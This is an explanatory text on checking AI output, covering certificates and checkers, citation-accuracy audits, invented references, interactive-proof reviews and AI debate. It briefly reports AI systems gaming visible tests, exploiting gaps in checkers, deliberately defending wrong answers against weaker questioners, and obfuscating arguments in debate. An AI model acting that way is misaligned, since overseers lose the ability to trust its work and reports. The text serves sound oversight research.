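Suppose an AI system writes a program to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and a programmer tests it on three pairs. It correctly returns 4 for 12 and 8, 7 for 21 and 14, and 3 for 9 and 6. But the program only subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so for 1071 and 462 it would return 609 instead of 21. More tests would quickly expose this error, but not one that occurs only on rare inputs, such as a calendar program's error on February 29. If a program gives correct results on 300 inputs drawn at random from real use, the programmer can be about 95% confident that it fails on fewer than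 1% of such inputs, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If it runs a million times a day, it could still fail thousands of times daily.

A test can also reject correct code. Many witnesses prove that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. For example, 19 × 1071 − 44 × 462 = 21. A test that expects exactly −3 and 7 would fail a program that returned 19 and −44, while a checker that does the arithmetic would accept either pair.

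Mistakes like this have distorted the measurement of AI systems. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro are collections of programming tasks from real software projects, with tests that check whether an AI system has solved each one. OpenAI audited both in 2026 and found tests that reject correct code. This can happen if a test requires a function name or error message that the task description never mentions. A system can then lose points for a good solution, or gain them because it learned the name from the original code during training.

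Tests are still worth having because they take little effort and catch many errors. They are most convincing if someone other than the code's author chose them and the author couldn't see them, because an AI system that can read the tests can write code that returns the expected results for those inputs and nothing useful for the rest. Where a certificate is available, the programmer can also build the checker into the program, so that it checks every answer the program gives in use as well as the ones she thought to test.

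### What to inspect in a checker

1. Write down exactly what follows when the checker accepts an answer, and compare that with the claim you need to settle. For a formal proof, this means reading the statement and its definitions.
2. List everything that must be true for an answer to be correct, including what seems too obvious to mention, and find the part of the checker that tests it. The pairs in LEDA's answers had to be on the list of allowed pairs, and nothing tested that.
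3. Make sure the checker reads the original input. A valid certificate for 1071 and 426 is no use to someone who asked about 462.
4. Try to fool it with wrong answers and plausible witnesses, such as 42 with −6 and 14. If a model will train against the checker, assume that it will find any gap you miss.
5. Give it correct answers in an unfamiliar form, such as 21 with 19 and −44, to see whether it rejects them.
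6. Find out what else it relies on, such as software libraries, axioms or an inventory of cables, and whether the AI system wrote any of this or can change it.
7. Decide in advance what happens after a rejection. The answer may be right and only the witness wrong, so the sensible response is often to ask for another witness or to check the answer some other way.

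## Attaching sources and quotations

A reader who wants to check that George Harrison released his first solo album in 1968 needs a document, because no calculation can prove it. An AI system can save the reader the search by citing one. Checking a citation takes more judgment than checking a certificate, because the reader has to find the right passage and decide whether it supports the claim and whether to believe it.

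### How a system attaches sources

A language model without access to documents can only write references by producing text that resembles those in its training data, so the author, title and web address may all look plausible without belonging to any real work. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that models without web access gave working links only 40% to 70% of the time. Few of the dead links had ever been real pages, as the Internet Archive held copies of at most 6.5% of the dead links the researchers looked up for any one model.

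Many systems therefore retrieve documents before writing, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes how the developer splits the documents into short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. The system then finds the passages closest to a user's question and gives them to the model along with the question. This largely prevents invented sources, but the search may miss the passage that matters, and the model may write an answer anyway. For example, a search for how many Grammys Beyoncé has won without her group Destiny's Child might find only her total and the date of the group's first award. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reports that answers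 to questions like this often strung such facts together.

The system also has to connect passages to sentences, and it can do so at different times:

- **While writing.** The developer tells the model to end each sentence with the number of the passage it comes from. The model may give the wrong number, or put a number on a sentence that it wrote from memory.
- **After writing.** The system finishes the answer and then searches for a passage to match each sentence. It may settle for a page on the same subject that doesn't support the sentence, and because it looks for agreement it is likely to overlook evidence against the answer.
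- **Before writing.** The system chooses the evidence and writes only from that. If it leaves out an important sentence, the answer will probably leave it out too.

*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs* compares all three on patients' questions about their hospital stays, using answers that cite individual sentences in the medical notes.

Deep-research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports, can also lose sources. Often one model takes notes and another writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a case in which the writing model paraphrased a note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders and dropped the citation. In another case, the writing model attached the wrong World Bank document to a finding that had the correct citation in the notes.

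### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test for whether a source supports a statement, called "attributable to identified sources". A cited passage *P* supports a statement *s* if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*."

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, and cites a paragraph that gives his birth date as February 25, 1943, and the album's release as November 1968. The paragraph doesn't state his age, but the reader can work it out from the dates, so the paragraph supports the statement. If the chatbot had written only "He was 25 years old", the reader would first have to work out who "he" was and what time the statement referred to.

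Whether a source supports a statement sometimes depends on what the reader already knows. A source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports the statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, but only for a reader who knows that these three films are the trilogy. The test also doesn't assess whether the source is reliable, so "According to this blog, the moon landing was staged" may be a correct attribution even though the blog is wrong.

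### Citation recall and precision

Liu and colleagues use this test to define two measures for a whole answer:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / all statements about the world

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

They count even obvious statements, such as that the Pope is Catholic, since what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

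Suppose an answer has 10 statements and 12 citations. Six statements have full support, three from one citation each and three from two citations each. Two statements have three citations between them, none of which supports them. The last two have no citations.

| | Statements | Citations | Citations that support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported, one citation each | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fully supported, two citations each | 3 | 6 | 6 |
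| Cited but unsupported | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Not cited | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 12 | 9 |

Citation recall is 6/10 = 60%, and citation precision is 9/12 = 75%. Deleting the three bad citations would raise precision to 100% and leave recall at 60%. Citing every available page after every sentence would tend to raise recall and greatly lower precision. A developer who reports only one of these measures can therefore make a poor system look good.

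A citation that supports only half of a statement is harder to score. If a sentence claims that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and one cited page confirms the first half while another confirms the second, Liu and colleagues count both citations as correct because together they support the sentence. If one page supports the whole sentence by itself, a citation to another page that supports only half doesn't count as correct.

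Neither measure shows whether the answer is true, because a statement may be correct without a citation, and a well-cited statement may repeat a mistake in its source.

### Audits of search engines and research agents

In early 2023 Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. The 34 people they hired to judge the answers rated them 4.5 out of 5 for usefulness on average, but citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences that needed support, and only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. YouChat's citations fully supported 11.1% of such sentences, against 68.7% for Perplexity. The engines with the most accurate citations tended to get the lowest ratings for usefulness (a correlation of −0.96), but with only four engines that is suggestive at best. Bing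 Chat often copied its sources closely, which made its citations accurate even when the copied text didn't answer the question.

Two years later the systems wrote much longer answers. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine configurations of search engines and research agents on 303 questions, 168 on debated subjects and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. A language model judged whether each source supported each statement. The results below are for the research agents and GPT-5's ordinary web search.

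| System | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

GPT-5's deep-research reports did best, but they averaged 142 statements with about 1.4 citations each, or about 200 citations per report. About 40 of those would be wrong, and a reader who spent a minute checking each citation would need more than three hours to find them.

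Some of the other figures look doubtful. Perplexity's reports averaged about six citations, 58% of which supported their statements. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that almost none of the relevant statements had any support. The text of *DeepTRACE* also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. The wide gap between the best and worst systems is probably real, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

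Other tests have produced different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark of 100 research tasks where citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another, built from Perplexity users' requests, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The benchmarks use different questions and scoring rules, so the gap doesn't show that one is wrong. Developers have released newer models since most of these audits.

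### Audits of medical and news answers

Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup, an automatic auditor for answers to medical questions. It takes a page from a site such as the Mayo Clinic's, has GPT-4 write a question that the page answers, and asks the model being tested that question. GPT-4 then splits the answer into statements and compares each one with every source the answer cites. A statement passes if any of the sources supports it, even if the answer cites that source for a different sentence.

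The published version of *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers seven models and 800 questions, which gave 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that their sources didn't support. GPT-4o with web search did comparatively well, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half its answers weren't fully supported.

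These two figures show that the unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers. If every statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% (0.7⁵) of answers with five statements would be fully supported, but more than half of GPT-4o's answers were. A reader who finds one unsupported statement in an answer therefore has good reason to check the rest of it.

A separate 2026 audit tested five chatbots with 250 prompts on health topics prone to misinformation. PsyPost reports that none produced a fully accurate list of references. But many of the prompts were designed to provoke bad answers, so ordinary patients may fare better.

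*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest test of AI news answers. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries examined how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. They found a significant problem in 45% of answers and a serious sourcing problem in 31%, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Sourcing problems included missing or wrong attributions. ASIS reports that Gemini had sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other assistants had them in less than 25%.

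### Invented references in papers and court filings

People are also putting references invented by AI into their own work. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. Searching a legal database would have shown whether the case existed.

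Academic papers have the same problem. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares two large studies of it. In *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues reported 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. The second study, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), covers several more fields and estimates that about 147,000 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. The two totals aren't comparable because the second is a statistical estimate for a different set of papers, but both studies found a steep rise. The second study also found more invented references in papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing.

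AI researchers have also published papers with invented references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found them in nearly 300 papers from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were from the most recent conference. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 invented references in papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Two-thirds were completely made up, and all 100 had several wrong details. Comparing the authors, year and journal with a library record will therefore usually expose an invented reference, even if its title is real.

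Reviewers need to confirm that a suspect reference is invented before accusing anyone. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) checked 464 suspect references in computing education papers by hand and classified only 30 of them, in 14 papers, as invented. At the field's main American conference, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

### Four ways a citation can fail

| Failure | How it shows | Who can find it |
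|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | The link is dead, no library lists the title, or the identifier leads to another work | Anyone, or a program |
| The source exists but doesn't support the claim | The passage is missing, concerns something else or contradicts the claim | Anyone who reads and understands the source |
| The source supports the claim but is unreliable | The author, date, method or a later retraction gives reason for doubt | Someone who knows the field |
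| The system found the source afterwards, and it didn't shape the answer | Nothing shows in the answer | Someone who can change the documents and run the system again |

A dead link doesn't prove that the system invented the source, since real pages also disappear. *ReportBench* (2025) describes a report in which Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a dead link as the source for a system that counts bus passengers from video. A reader should search for the title before concluding that the work doesn't exist. If she can't find it, she has no evidence for the statement either way.

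A quick look is often not enough to tell that a real source doesn't support the claim it is cited for. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) gives the example of a model that cites a real clinical trial as evidence of a large benefit when the trial found none. The title, authors and subject would all look right. The error is easier to spot when the subject is wrong, as when a paper on vitamin C is cited for a claim about bipolar disorder.

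Judging a source's reliability requires knowledge that isn't in the quoted passage. *When fluency outpaces provenance* says that a health source must be adequate for the reader's situation and for what she intends to do. Whether it is adequate depends on the study's design, its date, the people it covered and the institution behind it. A sound trial in young men may support a claim about a drug's safety and still be a poor reason to give the drug to Mrs. Lee. An "according to" test won't reveal this problem, but a system can help by displaying the study's details next to the citation.

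### When it matters that the source came afterwards

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and helped cause the model to write it. A model may instead answer from memory and then cite whatever passage seems to match, which they call post-rationalization. To test for this, they had a model answer questions using five passages and cite them. They then copied a few words from each answer into a passage the model hadn't cited for it, and ran the model again. When the new answer repeated the earlier statement, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if the passage was relevant and 12% of the time if it was random.

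In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with a much smaller model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article was still available.

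Citations moved in this way for 9% to 15% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers. The training made little difference, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points. That makes sense, since the reward didn't depend on the citations.

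Khan and Bhuyan describe about one citation in seven as unfaithful, but the test only measures how often a few matching words can lead the model to cite a source. The model's original citation for the Joker was correct, and nobody knows whether the model would have answered differently without the article.

The order doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know who played the Joker, because they can check the answer in the article however the system found it. It does matter in three situations.

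- **The evidence is mixed.** Suppose that of ten studies of a drug, two found a benefit and eight found none. A system that has already answered "it works" can search for support and cite one of the two. The citation passes the "according to" test, but the reader would have reached the opposite conclusion from all ten.
- **The documents change.** A hospital lowers the dose in its guideline, but the model still gives the old dose from memory and cites the new guideline. A pharmacist who opens it will see the error, but a busy one may assume that the system took the dose from there.
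- **The claim is about the process.** If an insurer tells a customer that it refused her claim on the basis of clause 12, a clause that someone found after the refusal makes that statement false, even if clause 12 would have justified it.

A developer can test whether an answer comes from its cited source by changing a fact in the source and running the system again. If the developer changes a dose in a guideline from 10 mg to 5 mg and the answer still gives 10 mg with the same citation, the number didn't come from the guideline. When the evidence is mixed, the system should search for sources that contradict the answer as well as sources that support it. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link each important claim to specific evidence and show contradictions.

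### Links, page numbers and quotations

The form of a citation determines how much work the reader must do to check it. If the source is a 40-page report, reading all of it at two minutes a page takes 80 minutes.

| What the system supplies | What the reader has to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the report | Search the report for the passage | Up to 80 minutes |
| A link and a page number | Read the page | 2 minutes |
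| A link and an exact quotation | Find the words and read around them | Less than a minute |

Searching the report for a keyword may be much faster, but a failed search is only weak evidence that the passage is missing, since the report may use other words. With only a link, a false citation takes the longest to check, because the reader has to go through all 40 pages to be sure the passage isn't there. If a check is worth 40 minutes of the pharmacist's time, as in the earlier example, she should skip reading the whole report but would gladly read one page.

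A page number can be wrong for another edition, and a web page may have none. An exact quotation avoids both problems, and a program can search the source for it. If the program finds it, the quotation is a certificate that those words appear in the source, but not that the system's claim is true. For example, the words "the drug reduced deaths" may come from the sentence "No trial has shown that the drug reduced deaths." The system should therefore highlight the quotation within its surrounding text.

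Readers also need to be able to open the source. The auditing software used in *DeepTRACE* could not get the text for roughly 15% of the links because the page was behind a paywall or no longer available. A system that saves a dated copy of each passage it uses can still show the evidence after the page changes, although copyright may limit how much it can display.

### Automatic support checkers

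Someone still has to judge whether each quotation supports its claim. Liu and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes to assess one answer with citations, and AI-generated reports have since grown far longer. Developers therefore use language models as support checkers, which take a statement and the text of a source and return "supported" or "not supported".

For SourceCheckup, three doctors judged 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict on 88% of the pairs, which was higher than the doctors' average agreement with one another. The checker in *DeepTRACE* had a correlation of 0.62 with human judgments on 100 pairs. If the checker and the people each marked half the pairs as supported, they would have agreed on about 81% of them. People don't always agree with one another either. When Liu and colleagues had three people assess the same answers,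 any two agreed on at least 82% of the judgments.

A citation checker that is 88% accurate is more useful for a system that often cites badly than for one that rarely does. Suppose it checks 1,000 citations and is right 88% of the time on both good and bad ones.

| | 250 citations are bad | 50 citations are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad citations flagged | 220 | 44 |
| Bad citations missed | 30 | 6 |
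| Good citations flagged | 90 | 114 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 29% | 72% |
| Failure rate according to the checker | 31% | 16% |

If only 5% of a system's citations are bad, the checker will also report a failure rate three times too high. An auditor can correct for this by having people check a random sample of both the flagged and unflagged citations. Without this correction, an automatic audit can identify a system that fails half the time but can't reliably tell a 3% failure rate from a 6% one.

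Checkers work best for deciding what people should read first. A program can first reject every quotation that doesn't appear in its source, which requires no judgment. A support checker can then test whether each remaining quotation supports its claim. The pharmacist would start with the quotations it flags, but she should read the source for any claim that could harm Mrs. Lee, even if the checker has passed it.

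## Checking a long argument in small parts

An argument can be too long for anyone to read even when each of its steps is easy to check. An AI system might produce a 2,000-line proof or a timetable for 300 conference sessions, and the person who must accept or reject it may have only an hour. She can choose some steps, ask the system for the details and check only those. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) call this "verifiability without transparency", because she bases her decision on the checks and never looks inside the model. They adapt interactive proofs from computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. In their version, the prover is a large language model and the verifier is a person, who can make mistakes.

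### How a review proceeds

In their main example, a language model has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The claim breaks down into a list of requirements. Each session must fit the times when its speakers and room are available, and two sessions that share a speaker or a room must not overlap. The organizer reviews the schedule as follows:

1. She writes out the full list of requirements before she asks the model anything, so its answers can't change what she checks.
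2. She decides what risk of accepting a faulty schedule she will tolerate, and how many rounds of questions she has time for.
3. In each round, she draws a requirement at random and asks the model for the records that bear on it.
4. She compares those records with the originals. If a speaker's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and the same speaker's panel starts at 10:15, the requirement fails and she rejects the schedule.
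5. If enough checks pass, she accepts. If she runs out of rounds first, she rejects.

A rejection therefore doesn't prove that the schedule has a conflict. She may also ask the model to explain an entry, but the explanation doesn't count as evidence, and asking for it uses up a round.

The schedule has to stay fixed throughout the review, and a revised schedule needs a new review. The guarantee covers only a single review. If each faulty schedule has up to a 5% chance of passing and the model submits 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is up to 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

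### One conflict among 20 requirements

Suppose the schedule has 20 requirements and one of them fails. Checking one requirement at random misses the conflict 95% of the time. If the organizer draws from the full list every time, so that requirements can repeat, *n* checks all miss the conflict with probability 0.95ⁿ. She needs 59 checks to bring this below 5%, so she would do better to read all 20 requirements. If she crosses off each requirement after drawing it, she still has to check 19 to bring the probability down to 5%, which is only one fewer than reading them all.

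The organizer may want to follow up on entries that look suspicious instead of choosing entries at random. Zhang and colleagues allow this if she still makes a random check with some fixed probability λ in each round. If a random check exposes a faulty schedule with probability ρ, each round exposes it with probability at least λρ. The model receives only the question, not whether she chose it at random. But her suspicions don't strengthen the guarantee, however good they are. For a schedule with 100 requirements and an organizer who does each check correctly 90% of the time, they calculate that she needs 332 passed checks if all are random and 1,663 if only one in five is.

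### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two matrices *A* and *B*, a program combines every row of *A* with every column of *B*, which takes a billion multiplications if each matrix has 1,000 rows and columns. In 1977, the computer scientist Rusins Freivalds published a test that checks a claimed product *C* without repeating this work. The checker draws a random column *t* of 0s and 1s, computes *A*(*Bt*), and compares it with *Ct*. If *C* is right, the two are always equal.

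For example, let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but an AI system returns 51 instead of 50. There are four choices of *t*.

| *t* | *A*(*Bt*) | *Ct* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
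| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

The test catches an error at least half the time for matrices of any size. If *C* is wrong, *D* = *AB* − *C* has a nonzero entry in some row *j* and column *k*. Changing the *k*-th number in *t* from 0 to 1, with the others fixed, changes the *j*-th number in *Dt* by the value of that entry, so the *j*-th number can't be 0 in both cases. At most half of the possible columns therefore miss the error, and five independently drawn random columns all miss it at most 1 time in 32. For the large matrices above, five tests take about 15 million multiplications instead of a billion. The checker must draw *t* after the system has submitted its final *C*, because a system with access to *t* could produce an error that the test misses.

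Sampling works well here because a single wrong number shows up in at least half of the possible tests, while the conflict in the schedule shows up in only one requirement out of 20. The larger the share of checks that reveal an error, the fewer random checks it takes to reduce the risk of false acceptance to 5%.

| Share of possible checks that expose the error | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
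| 1% | 299 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 50% | 5 |

If a fifth of the citations in a long report are bad, a reader who checks 14 at random will probably find a bad one. But a pharmacist looking for a single wrong dose among 100 should check all of them.

In theory, people can rewrite any formal proof so that an error shows in many places, and a checker who reads a few random places in the proof will almost always catch it. This result is called the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proof"). *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a borrowed example, in which a million computer scientists have dinner together. One of them could add up the entire bill line by line, but with the bill in the right format, a few queries would be enough. Encoding a proof this way takes a lot of computing, and Woodcock and colleagues thought the existing tools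 were limited to small or specialized computations. The theorem also doesn't apply to arguments in ordinary prose.

### The acceptance threshold

A person who keeps asking questions until she feels convinced may stop too early. Zhang and colleagues therefore give her a rule. Let *q* be the highest probability with which a check can pass a false claim, which is 0.95 for the schedule and 0.5 for Freivalds' test. She keeps a running value *M* that starts at 1. Each passed check divides *M* by *q*, and a failed check ends the review. If δ is the risk of false acceptance that she will tolerate, she accepts as soon as

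*M* ≥ 1/δ.

For a 5% risk, the threshold is 20. With Freivalds' test, *M* goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so she accepts after the fifth check.

The rule works because, if the claim is false, the next check passes with probability at most *q*, so the expected value of *M* after it is at most *q* × *M*/*q* = *M*. *M* is therefore like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and never gets better than fair odds. Such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. This limit holds even if the model adapts its answers to earlier questions, and regardless of the round in which *M* reaches the threshold.

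*M* doesn't give the probability that the claim is true, because that probability also depends on how common false claims are among those she reviews. A flag from an AI-writing detector has the same limitation.

### Allowing for human mistakes

People also misread records and make slips in arithmetic. Let *c* be the lowest probability with which the reviewer carries out a check correctly. In the worst case, every check she gets wrong passes a false claim, so Zhang and colleagues replace *q* with

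*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

If she misses a failed check 5% of the time, *q̄* for Freivalds' test is 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, and the bound on false acceptance for five checks rises from about 3% to 0.525⁵, or about 4%.

Mistakes can also lead the reviewer to reject a true claim. A true claim is sure to survive a round only if the model supplies what she asked for and she checks it correctly. If the model does so with probability at least *a* and she checks correctly with probability *c*, a true claim survives *n* rounds with probability at least (*ac*)*ⁿ*. For five rounds, this minimum is about 90% if the model always answers adequately and she checks correctly 98% of the time. It falls to 86% if the model answers adequately only 99% of the time.

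More checks therefore reduce one error and increase the other. The bounds below are for Freivalds' test with *c* = 0.98 and *a* = 1.

| Checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.3% | 94.1% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 88.6% |

A reviewer who wants no more than 5% false acceptance and 10% false rejection must do exactly five checks. For some tasks, no number of checks meets both targets. With the same 98% chance of passing each check, a correct schedule is guaranteed only a 30% chance of passing 59 random checks and a 67% chance of passing a check of all 20 requirements. The organizer should look again at an apparent conflict before rejecting the schedule, although this gives her a second chance to overlook a real conflict and changes the bound on false acceptance.

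Several small checks can be safer than one large check. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a reviewer to check a product of matrices with 20 rows and columns. The first is to multiply the matrices directly, which exposes any error if done correctly. They assume that the reviewer does this correctly only 93.8% of the time, so she may accept a false product up to 6.2% of the time. The second is to run five smaller checks, called Freivalds' tests. Under their assumptions, she then accepts a false product at most 3.3% of the time and a true one at least 91.1% of the time. These figures depend on an invented number for how mentally demanding each task is. If direct multiplication were half as demanding, it would also meet the targets for rejecting false products and accepting true ones.

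The bounds also have to hold in every round, even against a model whose answers are accurate but laid out so confusingly that people misread them. An average success rate from a trial doesn't guarantee that. *q* also has to come from the task itself, which is possible for the schedule only because the organizer can list everything that would make it faulty.

### Simulations with language models

Nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out such reviews reliably. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model defended an answer and another questioned it. The questioning model didn't use the acceptance threshold or any prescribed checks, and it could accept an answer without asking anything. The simulations therefore tested the looser claim that an answer is more likely to be right if it survives questioning unchanged. They used 198 difficult science questions from GPQA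 Diamond and 513 multiple-choice questions from a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam.

| Test | Answering model / questioning model | Wrong answers accepted unchanged | Right answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
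| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

Claude Haiku was a useful questioner on the easier test, but on the harder one it accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. It may have lacked the knowledge to challenge the parts that mattered, and a person who doesn't know the subject well would presumably have the same problem.

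In two further tests on GPQA Diamond, Claude Sonnet received the correct answer and instructions to defend a wrong one. In the first test, Claude Haiku questioned Sonnet and accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases. In the second, Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defense. Haiku accepted 18 wrong answers, a difference that could be due to chance. These tests cover only two ways of lying, so they can't give a value for *q*, which has to hold for every way of lying.

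### Debate

The organizer needed so many random checks because she didn't know where to look. If a second model found the conflict and pointed it out, she could confirm it with one check. This is the idea behind debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges which is right. Debate favors the truth only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

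Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Experimenters assign the expert the wrong answer half the time. A conversation with a chatbot has the same form, but a good chatbot is wrong far less often, so consultancy results don't show how accurate a chatbot's users are.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters, most from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story and could show the judge short, verified quotations from it. The judge hadn't read the story and had to choose between two answers to a question about it. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, in which a single expert argued for one answer, although the debates were about a third shorter. In about half of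 the mistaken consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In nearly half of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had missed a helpful argument or passage, and in a third, the judge had ended the debate before anyone could respond to her final reasoning. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), published a few months later, did find a difference, using similar stories but with language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. In tests with language models as judges, making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy, while making the consultants more persuasive lowered it. In both experiments, the judges could rely on the quotations being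 genuine, so they only had to decide what the quotations showed.

Debate also seems to help when judges already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with consultancy, where a single consultant argues for one answer. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear for people with mainstream views but could have been due to chance for skeptics. When people began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% were still right at the end.

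The newest experiment has weaker results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for several versions of a test on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half began with a false belief about the topic. For people who judged alone, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. The debate group's final score is modest, since guessing would have been right half the time. The group also started below 50%, so merely making people doubt their first answers would have moved its accuracy toward 50%. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy further, to 65.3%, but letting judges discuss the question added nothing.

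Replacing the human judge with a language model is risky. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. They cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

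### Objections to debate

A dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that an honest one can't efficiently refute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and describes it as a major obstacle in the theory of debate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which of a thousand steps is wrong, so the judge has to search at random again. An earlier proposal, prover-estimator debate, avoids the problem when a question splits into sufficiently stable parts, which roughly means that a small error about one part doesn't change the answer to the whole. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), an honest debater can then win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a protocol with a worst-case guarantee and proves that no protocol can improve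 on that guarantee without further assumptions about the human judgments. These mathematical results don't show whether a real judge will make the judgments correctly.

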